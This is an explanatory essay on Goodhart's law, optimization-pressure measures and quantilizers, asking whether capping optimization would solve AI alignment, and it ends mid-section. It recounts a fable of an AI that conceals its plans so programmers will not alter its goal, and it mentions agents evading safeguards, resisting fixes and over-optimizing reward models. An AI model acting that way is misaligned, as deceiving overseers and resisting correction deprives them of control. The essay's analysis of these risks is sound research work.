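# Would capping optimization pressure solve AI alignment if Goodhart's law were the only difficulty?

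## Proxies, Goodhart's law and how optimization pressure is measured

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what their designers want. Designers can rarely write down what they want in a form that a machine can score, so they train or instruct the system with a measurable proxy, such as customer ratings or profit. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the real aim once somebody optimizes it. Often, optimizing a proxy helps up to a point and then does harm. This suggests optimizing less, but how well that works depends on what counts as less optimization and which part of the system the limit applies to.

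### A trading agent

Jessica Taylor illustrated the danger with a trading agent while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. In her abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper*, the agent has the task of winning money on the stock market and "no regard for whether it accidentally causes a market crash". Its objective includes no penalty for causing one.

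The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not they can write it down. Here it is roughly profit from ordinary trading in a market that keeps working afterwards. The proxy is the measurable stand-in, the account balance. On a normal day, nearly everything a trader might do scores similarly on both. The scores differ widely for a plan that bets heavily on falling prices and then sets off a panic. The account gains a fortune, but the proxy doesn't count the harm from the panic because the designers never thought to include it.

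An agent's policy gives the probability of each available action in every situation. For a language model, it gives the probability of each response to a prompt. The base distribution gives the probability of each action before the proxy is used to select among them. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them, so the trading agent's base distribution could be the trades that human professionals make, weighted by how often they make them. A human trader might come up with the crash plan once in a hundred million decisions, so the base distribution would include the plan with a very low probability.

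That rarity makes the proxy look trustworthy. In *Another view of quantilizers*, Taylor assumes a proxy that does not overestimate the true objective by much on average over the base distribution, and points out that it can still be enormously wrong about any single improbable option. In the example above, suppose the account balance overstates the value of the crash plan by a billion dollars. At a probability of one in a hundred million, the plan adds ten dollars to the average error. An auditor who tested the proxy on ordinary trades would approve it. An agent that takes the highest-scoring option would choose the crash plan every time, and the error would be the full billion dollars.

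### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, made the idea more precise with a model in which every state of the world has a true value G and a proxy value M. A regulator who cannot see G accepts only the states whose M is above some threshold, and a higher threshold means stronger selection. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimization destroys the statistical relationship between G and M, and they distinguish four ways this can happen.

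The mildest form of Goodhart's law is regressional. If the proxy equals the true value plus random noise, an option with a very high score probably has both a high true value and lucky noise. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone and finds them good, but not as good as their height suggested. When value and noise are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable, an option with proxy score m has an expected true value of m/2, so a higher score still indicates a better option on average. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. Demski and Garrabrant note that a Bayesian estimate, which shrinks each score towards typical values, removes the predictable disappointment, but only for someone whose prior assumptions fit the world, and it need not lead to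 a better choice.

In the extremal case, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads low in winds stronger than it was designed to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant say this may happen because the designers fitted too simple a relationship to the range they had observed, or because the world itself works differently outside that range. The crash plan is an example of the extremal case, since profit is a fair sign of good trading at normal position sizes but a poor one when a position is large enough to move the whole market.

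In causal failure, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. For example, people carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying an umbrella does not make it rain. In adversarial failure, other agents exploit the proxy for their own ends, as in the story (possibly a legend) that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

Demski and Garrabrant think the four kinds of failure appear at roughly successive levels of optimization power, in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial, but the details are less uniform. In the regressional case, the gap between score and value widens steadily. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment* that whether further optimization becomes actively harmful depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. Extremal failure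 is the most closely tied to pressure, and it comes with little warning because weak optimization may never reach the region where the proxy breaks. Causal failure, as in the umbrella example, can occur on the first attempt. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that extreme interventions can achieve less than moderate ones, so restraint has some value against causal failure too, but it cannot correct a mistaken idea of what causes what.

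Adversarial failure depends partly on how hard the other side tries. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, even weak selection by a hostile agent is enough to hijack the regulator's choice. A system can also create its own adversary. A large enough search space is bound to contain some candidates that implement adversarial strategies, and Demski and Garrabrant expect the search to find them only when it is powerful. Limiting the system's own optimization would help in that case, but it would do little about a rival trader who has worked out how the agent scores its trades.

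### Three measures of pressure

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects options for their proxy score, measured against the base distribution. The idea of measuring optimization by how small a target it hits goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he proposed counting the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved and dividing by the total number of possible outcomes. The negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction is the amount of optimization in bits. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, achieving the second-best of eight outcomes counts as two bits, because two of the eight outcomes are at least that good.

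The same reasoning yields the simplest measure of pressure on a policy, the fraction q of options that survive selection. A quantilizer ranks the options in a base distribution by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and chooses among them in their original proportions. It therefore chooses each surviving option exactly 1/q times as often as the base distribution would, a multiple called the density ratio. This guarantees that its average harm, however harm is measured, is at most 1/q times what the base distribution would cause. With q = 0.01, it chooses each survivor 100 times as often and never chooses the other options.

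The second measure, the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), is the average logarithm of the density ratio, with the average taken over what the new policy actually does:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / π₀(a) )

Here π₀(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution and π(a) is its probability after selection. The result is zero if selection has changed nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses this quantity to measure how much optimization has taken place. When selection keeps the top fraction q, the ratio π(a)/π₀(a) is 1/q for every surviving option, so the average logarithm is ln(1/q). Keeping the top 1% therefore gives ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

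KL divergence is the usual measure of optimization pressure in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers tune a language model to score well with a reward model. The reward model is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, and its score is the proxy. Developers commonly reward a high score and subtract a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the untuned model. The best policy under that rule multiplies each response's base probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's proxy score, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*). A large β keeps the model near its base, and as β shrinks towards zero, the policy approaches plain maximization of the proxy score.

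The third measure is the number n in best-of-n, which draws n options from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the base distribution can be calculated from each option's percentile u in the proxy ranking, which runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The winner's percentile is at most u only if all n draws have percentiles of at most u, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density ratio at percentile u, n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of this ratio's logarithm, ln n + (n−1)·ln u, over the best of n draws. Since ln u averages −1/n for those winners, the KL divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n. For n = 100, that is 4.605 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats.

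Best-of-100 applies slightly less optimization pressure than keeping the top 1%, because the best of 100 draws falls outside the top 1% in about 37% of cases.

Many papers treated ln n − (n−1)/n as the exact KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and its base model. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound and can be far too high. Suppose a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the good one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.7 nats, however large n becomes. At n = 100 the formula still gives 3.6. It is accurate when every output is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice among the n draws, which is a fair description of long texts. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the bound by another route under weaker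 assumptions, and found that equality holds when each response has its own score and the scores vary continuously.

| Selection rule | KL divergence from base, in nats | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the top 10% | 2.3 | 10 |
| Keep the top 1% | 4.6 | 100 |
| Best of 4 | at most 0.6 | at most 4 |
| Best of 100 | at most 3.6 | at most 100 |
| Best of 60,000 | at most 10.0 | at most 60,000 |

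The last row is based on OpenAI's report that, in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and that best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied both methods using a second reward model in place of the humans. OpenAI also warns that the same KL divergence can have different effects depending on the method. For small amounts of KL divergence, best-of-n makes better use of each nat than reinforcement learning does, but for large amounts it requires a prohibitive amount of computation.

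The right-hand column matters because KL divergence is an average, so it can hide a large increase in the probability of a rare action. Under either best-of-100 or a top-1% rule, the crash plan, at one in a hundred million in the base distribution, can rise to at most one in a million. Suppose instead that a policy trades exactly like the base except that it carries out the crash plan once in every thousand decisions. This makes the plan 100,000 times as frequent, yet the policy's KL divergence from the base is about 0.01 nats, far less than that of best-of-4.

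All three measures also depend on the base. The crash plan is extremely rare if the base is the behavior of human traders, but it would require almost no optimization pressure if the base were the behavior of traders who start panics for a living. A number of nats therefore means little unless we know which base the designers chose.

### Where a cap can fall

A cap is any deliberate limit on optimization pressure. *Mild optimization*, an entry on the alignment reference site Arbital, illustrates the behaviour a cap should produce with a system that is asked to paint a car pink, paints it and stops. Mild optimization means pursuing a goal to a limited degree, and it requires limiting how hard the system selects among plans. A modest target is not enough, because extreme plans can also meet it. A rule that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success also accepts one that goes to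 absurd lengths to reach 99.999999%, and a trading agent that needs to earn only a million dollars may still earn it by crashing the market.

Selection can happen both during training and at run time. During training, an algorithm adjusts the policy towards actions that score well on the proxy, and developers can restrain it with a KL penalty or by stopping early. At run time, the finished system may generate several candidates and score them before it acts, and the natural limits are a small n or a large q. Mroueh separates the two for language models, and a limit on one does not limit the other. OpenAI found that WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, did better with best-of-64 selection than with its reinforcement learning. By the formula above, that selection applies up to 3.2 nats, which a developer who monitored only the training run would miss.

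Search may also happen inside the network. Demski and Garrabrant argue that any search through a space rich enough to contain agents may turn up a candidate that is itself searching for something. A trained model of this kind is called a learned optimizer. Arbital would count the optimizing power of such inner searchers against the limit, but the usual measures are poorly suited to this. If designers take a trained network as their base distribution, and that network already compares plans before it produces an answer, then the comparison is part of the base and counts as zero nats. An agent could run at n = 1, with no selection among its outputs, and still have weighed thousands of trades.

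Lastly, a cap can limit the system's overall capability, for example through a smaller model or less computing power. Such a cap can help because, as Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* explains, a more powerful system implicitly searches a larger space of options and can find smaller loopholes in its proxy. A weak trading agent might have the crash plan among its options but never recognize that it would be profitable. A stronger agent, with a better model of how panics spread, would rank the same plan near the top, which would move it into the surviving 1% even with q fixed at 0.01. Limiting capability guards against this, but it also makes the agent worse at the trades its designers want.

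Suppose that strong optimization of flawed proxies were the only difficulty in alignment. Would capping optimization in one or more of these places solve alignment, and could the capped system still do the work people wanted it for?

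## Three views of where the difficulty lies, and what a successful cap would show

Whether a cap would solve alignment depends partly on what makes alignment hard, and people who work on it disagree about that. Some think nearly all of the difficulty comes from strongly optimizing flawed proxies, while others treat over-optimization as one of several separate difficulties. A few deny that an AI system's values need to be robust to extreme optimization, because they see no need to build systems that optimize that way.

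### The proxy-only view

The proxy-only view is that alignment is difficult only because proxies are flawed and optimization is strong. Gordon Seidoh Worley, who writes about alignment, comes close to this view, though he does not think better proxies would be enough. An article on the blog of the nonprofit Partnership on AI worried him because its title seemed to imply that picking the right metrics is "necessary and sufficient" for aligned AI.

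His own argument rests on Goodhart's curse, Yudkowsky's name for the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. The optimizer's curse is a statistical effect in which anyone who picks the best-looking of many options tends to pick one they have overestimated, even if their estimates are right on average.

Suppose the trading agent knows a routine trade that will earn $8,000. It can also consider exotic trades, all of which would earn nothing. Its estimates for the exotic trades are right on average, but their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $4,000. Each exotic trade then has about a 2.3% chance of looking better than the routine one. If the agent considers ten of them, there is a 21% chance that at least one looks better, in which case the agent chooses it and forgoes the $8,000. With 30 exotic trades the chance is about 50%, and with 300 it is 99.9%.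 In the regressional case described earlier, every score was equally noisy, so the option with the highest score was still the best bet. Here the noise is uneven, so a wider search favors the options that the agent understands least.

Worley argues that all alignment schemes select on something observable, such as inferred preferences or human approval, which is never quite what people want. He expects any such scheme to lose alignment under enough optimization pressure, and people may not notice because they are watching the observable. A Bayesian correction does not reassure him, because optimization could then exploit mistakes in the correction's assumptions.

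Worley doubts that a cap would work, because he does not see how a system could do better than choosing at random without enough optimization. A reader objected that someone can help a friend write a post with only mild effort, and the result is nothing like random. Worley answered that mildness only shrinks the bias, and that he would want a finite bound on how far the system can stray as pressure grows.

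He is right that some bias remains in the trading example. An agent that considers only ten exotic trades still has a 21% chance of a bad choice, which costs it about $1,600 on average. But a trading firm could tolerate that. Leftover bias is a serious objection to a cap only if even small errors are intolerable or rare errors are enormous. The quantilizer's limit on average harm is also a finite bound of the kind he asks for, and for any fixed q it holds no matter how good the system becomes at ranking options.

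Another reader questioned whether the optimizer's curse matters at all. A machine that could tell which of two options is better, without estimating how good either one is, would choose the same actions as a machine that does make estimates. It could never be disappointed, because it would have no expectations. The reader concluded that disappointment is harmless and that only a wrong objective is dangerous. The reader is right about disappointment being harmless, but a ranking machine with the same noisy judgment would still pick the exotic trade and lose the $8,000.

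Another reply was that Worley's conclusion concerns the limit of unbounded pressure, and that if real systems level off well short of that limit, designers only have to keep the errors tolerable. Worley responded that he expects AI capabilities to grow too fast for people to notice deviations and correct them. His argument therefore depends on the speed of progress as well as on proxies, and it would be much weaker if people had time to find and repair each flaw.

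### Over-optimization as one difficulty among several

*The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL* also identifies a single source of difficulty, but locates it in how competent systems respond to being fixed. Machine learning is fragile, and engineers normally cope by deploying a system, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. A sufficiently competent agent tends to interfere with those fixes, so flaws in its training that would otherwise have been temporary become catastrophic. The flawed objective still contributes, but the harm comes from people losing the ability to change it. One commenter replied that there are several core problems, which is also Yudkowsky's position.

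Arbital connects mild optimization to "one of the three core reasons" why it is hard to align an AI that is superhuman in at least some respects. The reason it gives is that powerful optimization puts stress on whatever weaknesses the system has. It does not list the other two. A talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2016, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*, contains a likely match. In it he compares alignment to three kinds of engineering:

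- Rockets are difficult because enormous stress breaks parts that hold up under ordinary conditions. An algorithm running at a smarter-than-human level may break in the same way.
- Space probes are difficult because engineers may get only one attempt. They can plan to send software updates, but some failures prevent any further update.
- Cryptography is difficult because a clever adversary looks for weaknesses. If something goes wrong, an AI system might search for ways around its own safeguards.

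The rocket comparison and Arbital's stated reason both describe heavy optimization pressure acting on a flawed system, though the match between them is an inference.

A cap would relieve the rocket problem directly and help somewhat with the other two, even if the three have different causes. It could make a fatal first mistake less likely for the designers of a space probe, though it would not give them a second attempt. A system that searches less is also less likely to find a way around its safeguards.

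A fable in the same MIRI talk shows how the difficulties combine. Programmers build an AI to produce smiles, and at first it can do so only by making people happy. After an upgrade, it considers giving people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for administering drugs, and after another upgrade it considers altering people's brains to make them produce opiates. By now it also understands that the programmers would change its goal if they saw this coming, so it keeps its outward behavior reassuring.

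A defender of the proxy-only view could say that the choice of smiles as a proxy caused everything in this story, since a system with the right goal would have no reason to hide its plans. Yudkowsky could answer that the same bad proxy would have caused only minor trouble in a system that could not hide its plans or resist repair. The two sides agree about what happens but disagree about which of the necessary conditions to call the difficulty.

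The choice among these views affects where the remedy should go. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky attributes practically all of the real lethality to the need to succeed on the first critical try. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed. On this view, most of the difficulty is the space-probe problem, which a cap helps with only indirectly.

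Arbital accordingly treats mild optimization as one layer of protection. A mild optimizer might still adopt a low-effort plan that fills the galaxies with pink cars, so the page recommends combining mildness with a penalty for side effects and a small, clearly achievable goal. The layers support each other, because a mild optimizer is less likely to exploit any flaw in the side-effect penalty. Arbital also warns designers not to leave known flaws in place on the assumption that a fallback will catch them.

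### Values that need not survive extreme optimization

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, rejects a premise that Worley and Yudkowsky largely share. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he describes a common alignment strategy in which designers capture what they want in a loss function, the formula that scores a network's errors during training. They then train the AI with it and try to make the AI care only about that objective. This works only if the objective remains safe when a smart agent optimizes it directly, a requirement Turner calls "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". He sees a loss function as a tool for shaping the machinery inside a network, which it can do well even if it isn't something the network should maximize.

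Turner also uses the example of his brother, who cares about him imperfectly, as people ordinarily do. He expects that if his brother became a superintelligent dictator, the future would still contain a great deal that Turner values, though he grants that it could be quite bad for other reasons. If strong optimization always destroyed what an imperfect set of values leaves out, then either his brother's care would have to be perfect or that future would be worthless to Turner. Turner thinks neither is true, so he rejects the claim that strong optimization always does this.

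Turner tests the argument in an imagined dialogue with Yudkowsky. The imagined Yudkowsky objects that evolution spent many generations selecting for care between relatives, and no such process has worked on AI. Turner answers that this explains where the care came from but not why optimization would leave it intact. The imagined Yudkowsky then suggests that humans avoid Goodhart's curse because they search too weakly. Turner asks what "weakly" means, and why anyone should assume that a capable AI must search in the dangerous way. He concedes that if he rated an astronomical number of plans for improving himself and adopted the top-rated one, the result might be worse than doing nothing, but he would not use that procedure because he knows this.

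The concession brings him closer to the advocates of mild optimization than he may intend. A caring brother selects only lightly among the plans that occur to him, and plans that would ruin his sibling hardly ever occur to him, so most of the protection comes from the base distribution of plans. A designer who took this seriously would worry less about writing a flawless proxy and more about which plans a system generates, though how hard the system then selected among them would still matter.

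The example of the brother is limited evidence because it relies on introspection and on a forecast about a person with powers no human has had. Turner now considers his presentation of the argument somewhat confused. A reader who shares his forecast has a reason to reject the claim that any imperfection leads to disaster, but the example doesn't show how to give an AI the same kind of care.

Like Turner, *What is it to solve the alignment problem* rejects the demand for values that withstand any amount of optimization. It describes an early picture of success as AI "whose values we're happy to see optimized for ~arbitrarily hard", calls this the wrong standard, and turns to more limited goals, such as avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI. Yudkowsky does not ask for perfect values either. In *AGI Ruin* he says he would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than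 a billion people. He and Turner disagree mainly about whether anyone could build a very capable system that meets even a modest standard.

### If proxies are the only difficulty, is a cap enough?

Capping the optimization and seeing whether the trouble stops would not settle the dispute. A cap can suffice even when flawed proxies and strong optimization are not the only difficulty, and it can be insufficient even when they are.

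A cap can fail even when the proxy is the whole problem, because some proxies are misleading at every level of pressure. For example, frequent trading runs up fees, and the busiest traders earn the least. The designers of the trading agent might still score it by how many trades it makes, in the mistaken belief that busy traders are good traders.

Let M be the proxy score and G the true value, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Then G equals ρM plus independent noise. If a selection rule keeps the options with the highest scores, the noise averages out, and the average G of the survivors is ρ times their average M. For the top fraction q, the average M is φ(z)/q, where z is the cutoff score and φ is the height of the normal curve there. This comes to 0.80 for the top half, 1.75 for the top 10% and 2.67 for the top 1%.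 Multiplying by ρ gives the change in true value:

| Options kept | Helpful proxy (ρ = 0.5) | Irrelevant proxy (ρ = 0) | Misleading proxy (ρ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 50% | +0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Top 10% | +0.88 | 0 | −0.88 |
| Top 1% | +1.33 | 0 | −1.33 |

With the misleading proxy, a cap that keeps the top half limits the damage to 0.40 instead of 1.33. But no cap makes the proxy useful, and the only way to avoid damage altogether is not to select at all. The agent has no hidden goals and faces no adversary, so the harm comes entirely from optimizing a flawed proxy.

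A defender of the cap could reply that this is not Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the failure as one in which a metric that can improve a system is pushed until further optimization is useless or harmful. A count of trades that does harm from the start does not fit that description. (Their causal category fits awkwardly too, since handing out umbrellas does not bring rain, however many are handed out.) If the proxy-only view covers only failures that fit, then some amount of pressure helps by definition, and a cap set at that amount prevents the later harm. This saves the claim but leaves it with little content, because designers still don't know where the turning point lies or whether the improvement before it is worth having.

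A misleading proxy of this kind is often easy to detect. An auditor who compared trade counts with profits on ordinary days would soon see the negative correlation, whereas the crash plan escapes notice because it is so rare. Such a proxy is dangerous when nobody can measure the true objective even on ordinary days. For example, if human raters cannot check long technical answers, they may prefer confident wrong answers to cautious right ones. Selecting by their ratings would then make the answers worse at any level of optimization pressure, and the ratings would not reveal the decline.

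### If a cap is enough, were proxies the only difficulty?

The converse fails because a weak system is harmless whatever its goals. Yudkowsky gives an extreme example in *AGI Ruin*, remarking that "a sponge is very passively safe". If the trading agent's goal were to crash the market but its model were too small to tell a share from a bond, it would do no damage. A cap on total capability would then be enough for safety, even though the proxy was never the problem. The same holds for goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal despite a correct training signal. Without the competence, the wrong goal would do little harm.

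A cap on capability removes something that every dangerous AI system needs, just as shutting off the oxygen puts out a fire whatever lit it. The cap's success is therefore no evidence about where the danger came from.

Some invented numbers show how much the kind of cap matters. Suppose an observer thinks the proxy-only view is as likely to be true as false. A severe cap on capability would almost certainly make the system harmless in either case, so its success should leave the observer at 50%. Now suppose a narrower cap limits only selection by the proxy, and has a 90% chance of making the system harmless if the proxy-only view is true and a 30% chance if there are other sources of danger. Success would raise the observer's confidence in the proxy-only view to 75%. Failure would lower it to 12.5%, since the cap has a 10% chance of failing if the view is true and a 70% chance if it is false.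 With these numbers, failure is stronger evidence than success, because a system with other sources of danger may also be harmless when selection is weak.

### Which cap would make the test informative

An informative cap has to limit how strongly the proxy selects among options while leaving everything else unchanged, including the system's knowledge, abilities and learned goals. Lowering n in best-of-n, or raising q in a quantilizer, comes close if the underlying model stays the same. Switching to a smaller model doesn't meet this standard because it also removes knowledge and skill. Limiting the agent's account to $1,000 doesn't meet it either, because that contains the damage from both a bad proxy and a malicious goal.

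Even a well-chosen cap leaves a gap, since it varies the pressure but not the proxy. A better experiment varies both. The proxy-only view predicts the following pattern, provided that the base is harmless and the proxy is helpful at first:

| What the selection rule scores | Weak selection | Strong selection |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed proxy | Little harm | Serious harm |
| True objective | Little harm | Little harm |

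Strong selection for the true objective is the most revealing case. If the system does serious harm even then, the proxy cannot be the cause. Nobody can run this test with everything people want as the objective, but experimenters can run it in a simulation where they stipulate the true objective, much as Gao and colleagues did with their second reward model.

Harm under weak selection for the flawed proxy would be harder to interpret. The proxy might be misleading from the start, or the base model might be dangerous. Running the system at n = 1 would help distinguish these cases, because the proxy then plays no part in choosing among outputs. Any remaining harm would come from the model, including the effects of its earlier training.

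A reassuring result would apply mainly to systems like the one tested. In the same MIRI essay, Yudkowsky argues that many alignment problems will not appear naturally until systems are capable enough to be dangerous. He gives the example of a system that behaves well to deceive its programmers.

Designers could try to limit the search inside the network as well as the selection among its outputs. But the ability to compare plans internally may be much of what makes the system capable, in which case limiting that search would also limit capability. The broader cap would then be more likely to prevent harm, but its success would be weaker evidence for the proxy-only view.

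Finally, a cap can suffice in principle without producing a usable system. It suffices in principle if some setting keeps the harm acceptably low. Such a setting exists whenever the base is harmless, because a quantilizer with q = 1 does what the base does. The trading agent would then trade like the human professionals it copies, and its owners would gain nothing except perhaps lower wage costs. A usable system has to do the work people wanted at a safe setting. With the helpful proxy in the first table, moving from the top 1% to the top half loses about 70% of the improvement.

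How much loss is acceptable depends on the job. A firm might be content with a slightly better trader. Yudkowsky has in mind a system powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, and he believes no task is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to achieve that. He could accept that a cap suffices in principle and still reject it as a solution. Worley similarly doubts that a capped system would beat random choice. Both objections concern what a capped system could accomplish, so even if they are right, flawed proxies could still be the only source of danger.

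## The case that a cap is enough: quantilizers and their guarantee

If flawed proxies were the only difficulty, designers would need a cap that keeps harm low even when they don't know where the proxy is wrong. Taylor's quantilizer, which she presented in a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI and ethics, is the best-known design of this kind, and it comes with a proof. MIRI describes it as a formal version of satisficing, or settling for an action that is good enough by some threshold.

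### How a quantilizer chooses

To find the top fraction q, a quantilizer starts with the option that has the highest proxy score and works down the ranking, adding up base probabilities until the total reaches q. If the last option would push the total past q, the quantilizer counts only the part of its probability needed to reach q exactly. It then samples from these options in proportion to the probability counted for each.

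*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of why capping optimization might help. A language model has three possible responses to a prompt. Two are ordinary, each with a base probability of 49%, and have true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third is a "hack" with a base probability of 2% and an acceptability of 0.4. The proxy gives 60% of its weight to acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature that the hack has a lot of, so the three responses score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Over the base distribution, the proxy correlates strongly with acceptability (about 0.88), but a maximizer would return the hack every time.

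Applying a quantilizer to the same numbers gives these results:

| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of the hack | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.04 | 50% | 0.65 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.40 |

At q = 0.5 the quantilizer does much better than the base model, because it drops the mediocre response while the hack stays rare. Below about q = 0.06 it does worse than the base model. The hack ranks highest, so it is never removed, and its share doubles each time the designers halve q.

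### The guarantee and its proof

Let p(a) be the base probability of option a and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. Every option above the cutoff has Q(a) = p(a)/q. An option at the cutoff may have less, and discarded options have zero. So for every option,

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q

Now let c(a) be any hidden cost of option a that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all options gives

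Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a)·c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's expected cost, which completes the proof. It requires c(a) to be non-negative, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality. Otherwise the cost can be anything. The designers don't have to measure it or even think of it, and it may be concentrated in exactly the options that score highest on the proxy.

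Suppose human traders would choose the market-crash plan once in a million decisions, a hundred times as often as in the earlier example. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer chooses it at most once in ten thousand decisions. Because the crash plan has the highest proxy score, it is in the top 1% from which the quantilizer samples, and the quantilizer chooses it exactly that often. If a crash does a billion dollars of damage that the account balance doesn't record, the expected hidden cost per decision is $1,000 for the human traders and $100,000 for the quantilizer.

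A maximizer has no such limit. It would choose the crash plan every time, a millionfold increase over human traders. If they came up with the plan only once in a trillion decisions, the maximizer would still choose it every time, a trillionfold increase. Making the base distribution safer therefore makes a quantilizer safer but doesn't help with a maximizer, as long as the plan remains possible.

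A quantilizer can work from a sample instead of a complete list of options. It draws N options from the base distribution, ranks them, keeps the best qN and picks one of those at random. Each draw has at most a 1/(qN) chance of being the final choice. On average, N·p(a) of the draws are option a, so the chance of choosing a is again at most p(a)/q. Each decision requires at least 1/q draws, and the system has to score every one.

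Training a network to behave this way without the repeated sampling is harder. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of a related idea called how to train a quantilizer an open problem. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Why no rule with the same guarantee scores higher

Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among rules that keep costs low in this sense. If designers require expected cost to stay within 1/q times the base level for every possible non-negative cost, they can't let any option be more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base. A cost that fell only on an option above that ratio would break the requirement.

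With this ceiling on every option, a quantilizer gets the highest possible average proxy score. It gives the highest-scoring option as much probability as the ceiling allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. No other allocation does better, because moving probability from a lower-scoring option to a higher-scoring one that is still below its ceiling always raises the average.

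Best-of-100 selection, for example, has the same ceiling as a top-1% quantilizer and therefore the same cost guarantee. But if proxy scores are normally distributed, best-of-100 averages only about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 2.7 for the quantilizer, because best-of-100 sometimes picks an option outside the top 1%.

A quantilizer keeps the top of the ranking, where the crash plan is, because Taylor's guarantee has to hold wherever the errors are, and they could just as well be a little further down. Discarding the top would lower the proxy score without improving the guarantee. Designers could do better if they had good reason to suspect the top-scoring options, but the theorem doesn't assume they have that information.

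Some designs try to get a similar effect by choosing the action with the highest weighted sum of proxy value and resemblance to human behavior. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that these designs can incur unlimited losses because they still settle on a single action. When there is a continuum of possible actions, each has a base probability of zero, so choosing one with certainty makes the density ratio infinite. Spreading its choice over many actions protects a quantilizer, since the hidden loss cannot be large in all of them if it is small on average in the base.

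### What the guarantee takes for granted

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is, because a quantilizer can multiply the base's expected harm by up to 1/q. With q = 0.01, the base must be at least a hundred times safer than the designers require the finished system to be. If human traders set off a crash once in a thousand decisions, the same quantilizer could do so once in ten. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers depend strongly on how designers specify the base. For example, random sequences of market orders might include many more crash plans than human trades do, and most of the rest would be useless.

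The proof also covers only a single decision. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where separate choices that look harmless can add up to a plan no human would have followed.

Another problem arises when ordinary options already have large effects. Suppose that, through long chains of consequences, half of all normal trades eventually do a million dollars of damage and the other half do a million dollars of good. The base distribution is harmless on balance. Measured against doing nothing, however, its expected cost is $500,000 per decision. The top-1% guarantee then allows an expected cost of up to $50 million, which is more than any of these trades could cost, so it rules nothing out. In the worst case, the ranking favors the damaging half, and the agent picks only damaging trades, with no good ones to offset them. MIRI's summary lists this among the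 known weaknesses.

Finally, the proof assumes that an option does the same harm whoever chooses it. That may not hold when other people respond to the agent. A trade might be harmless when a human makes it occasionally but ruinous once rival traders know that a machine favors it. The harm then depends on the quantilizer's own policy, so we can no longer use data from human trading to bound it.

### When the top of the ranking is the costly part

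Even if the base distribution is safe, the top fraction q may not contain good options. Whether it does depends on how hidden harm varies with proxy score. A quantilizer does well when most high-scoring options do little harm and only the few at the very top are very harmful, because it then usually picks a good option and only occasionally picks one of the very harmful ones.

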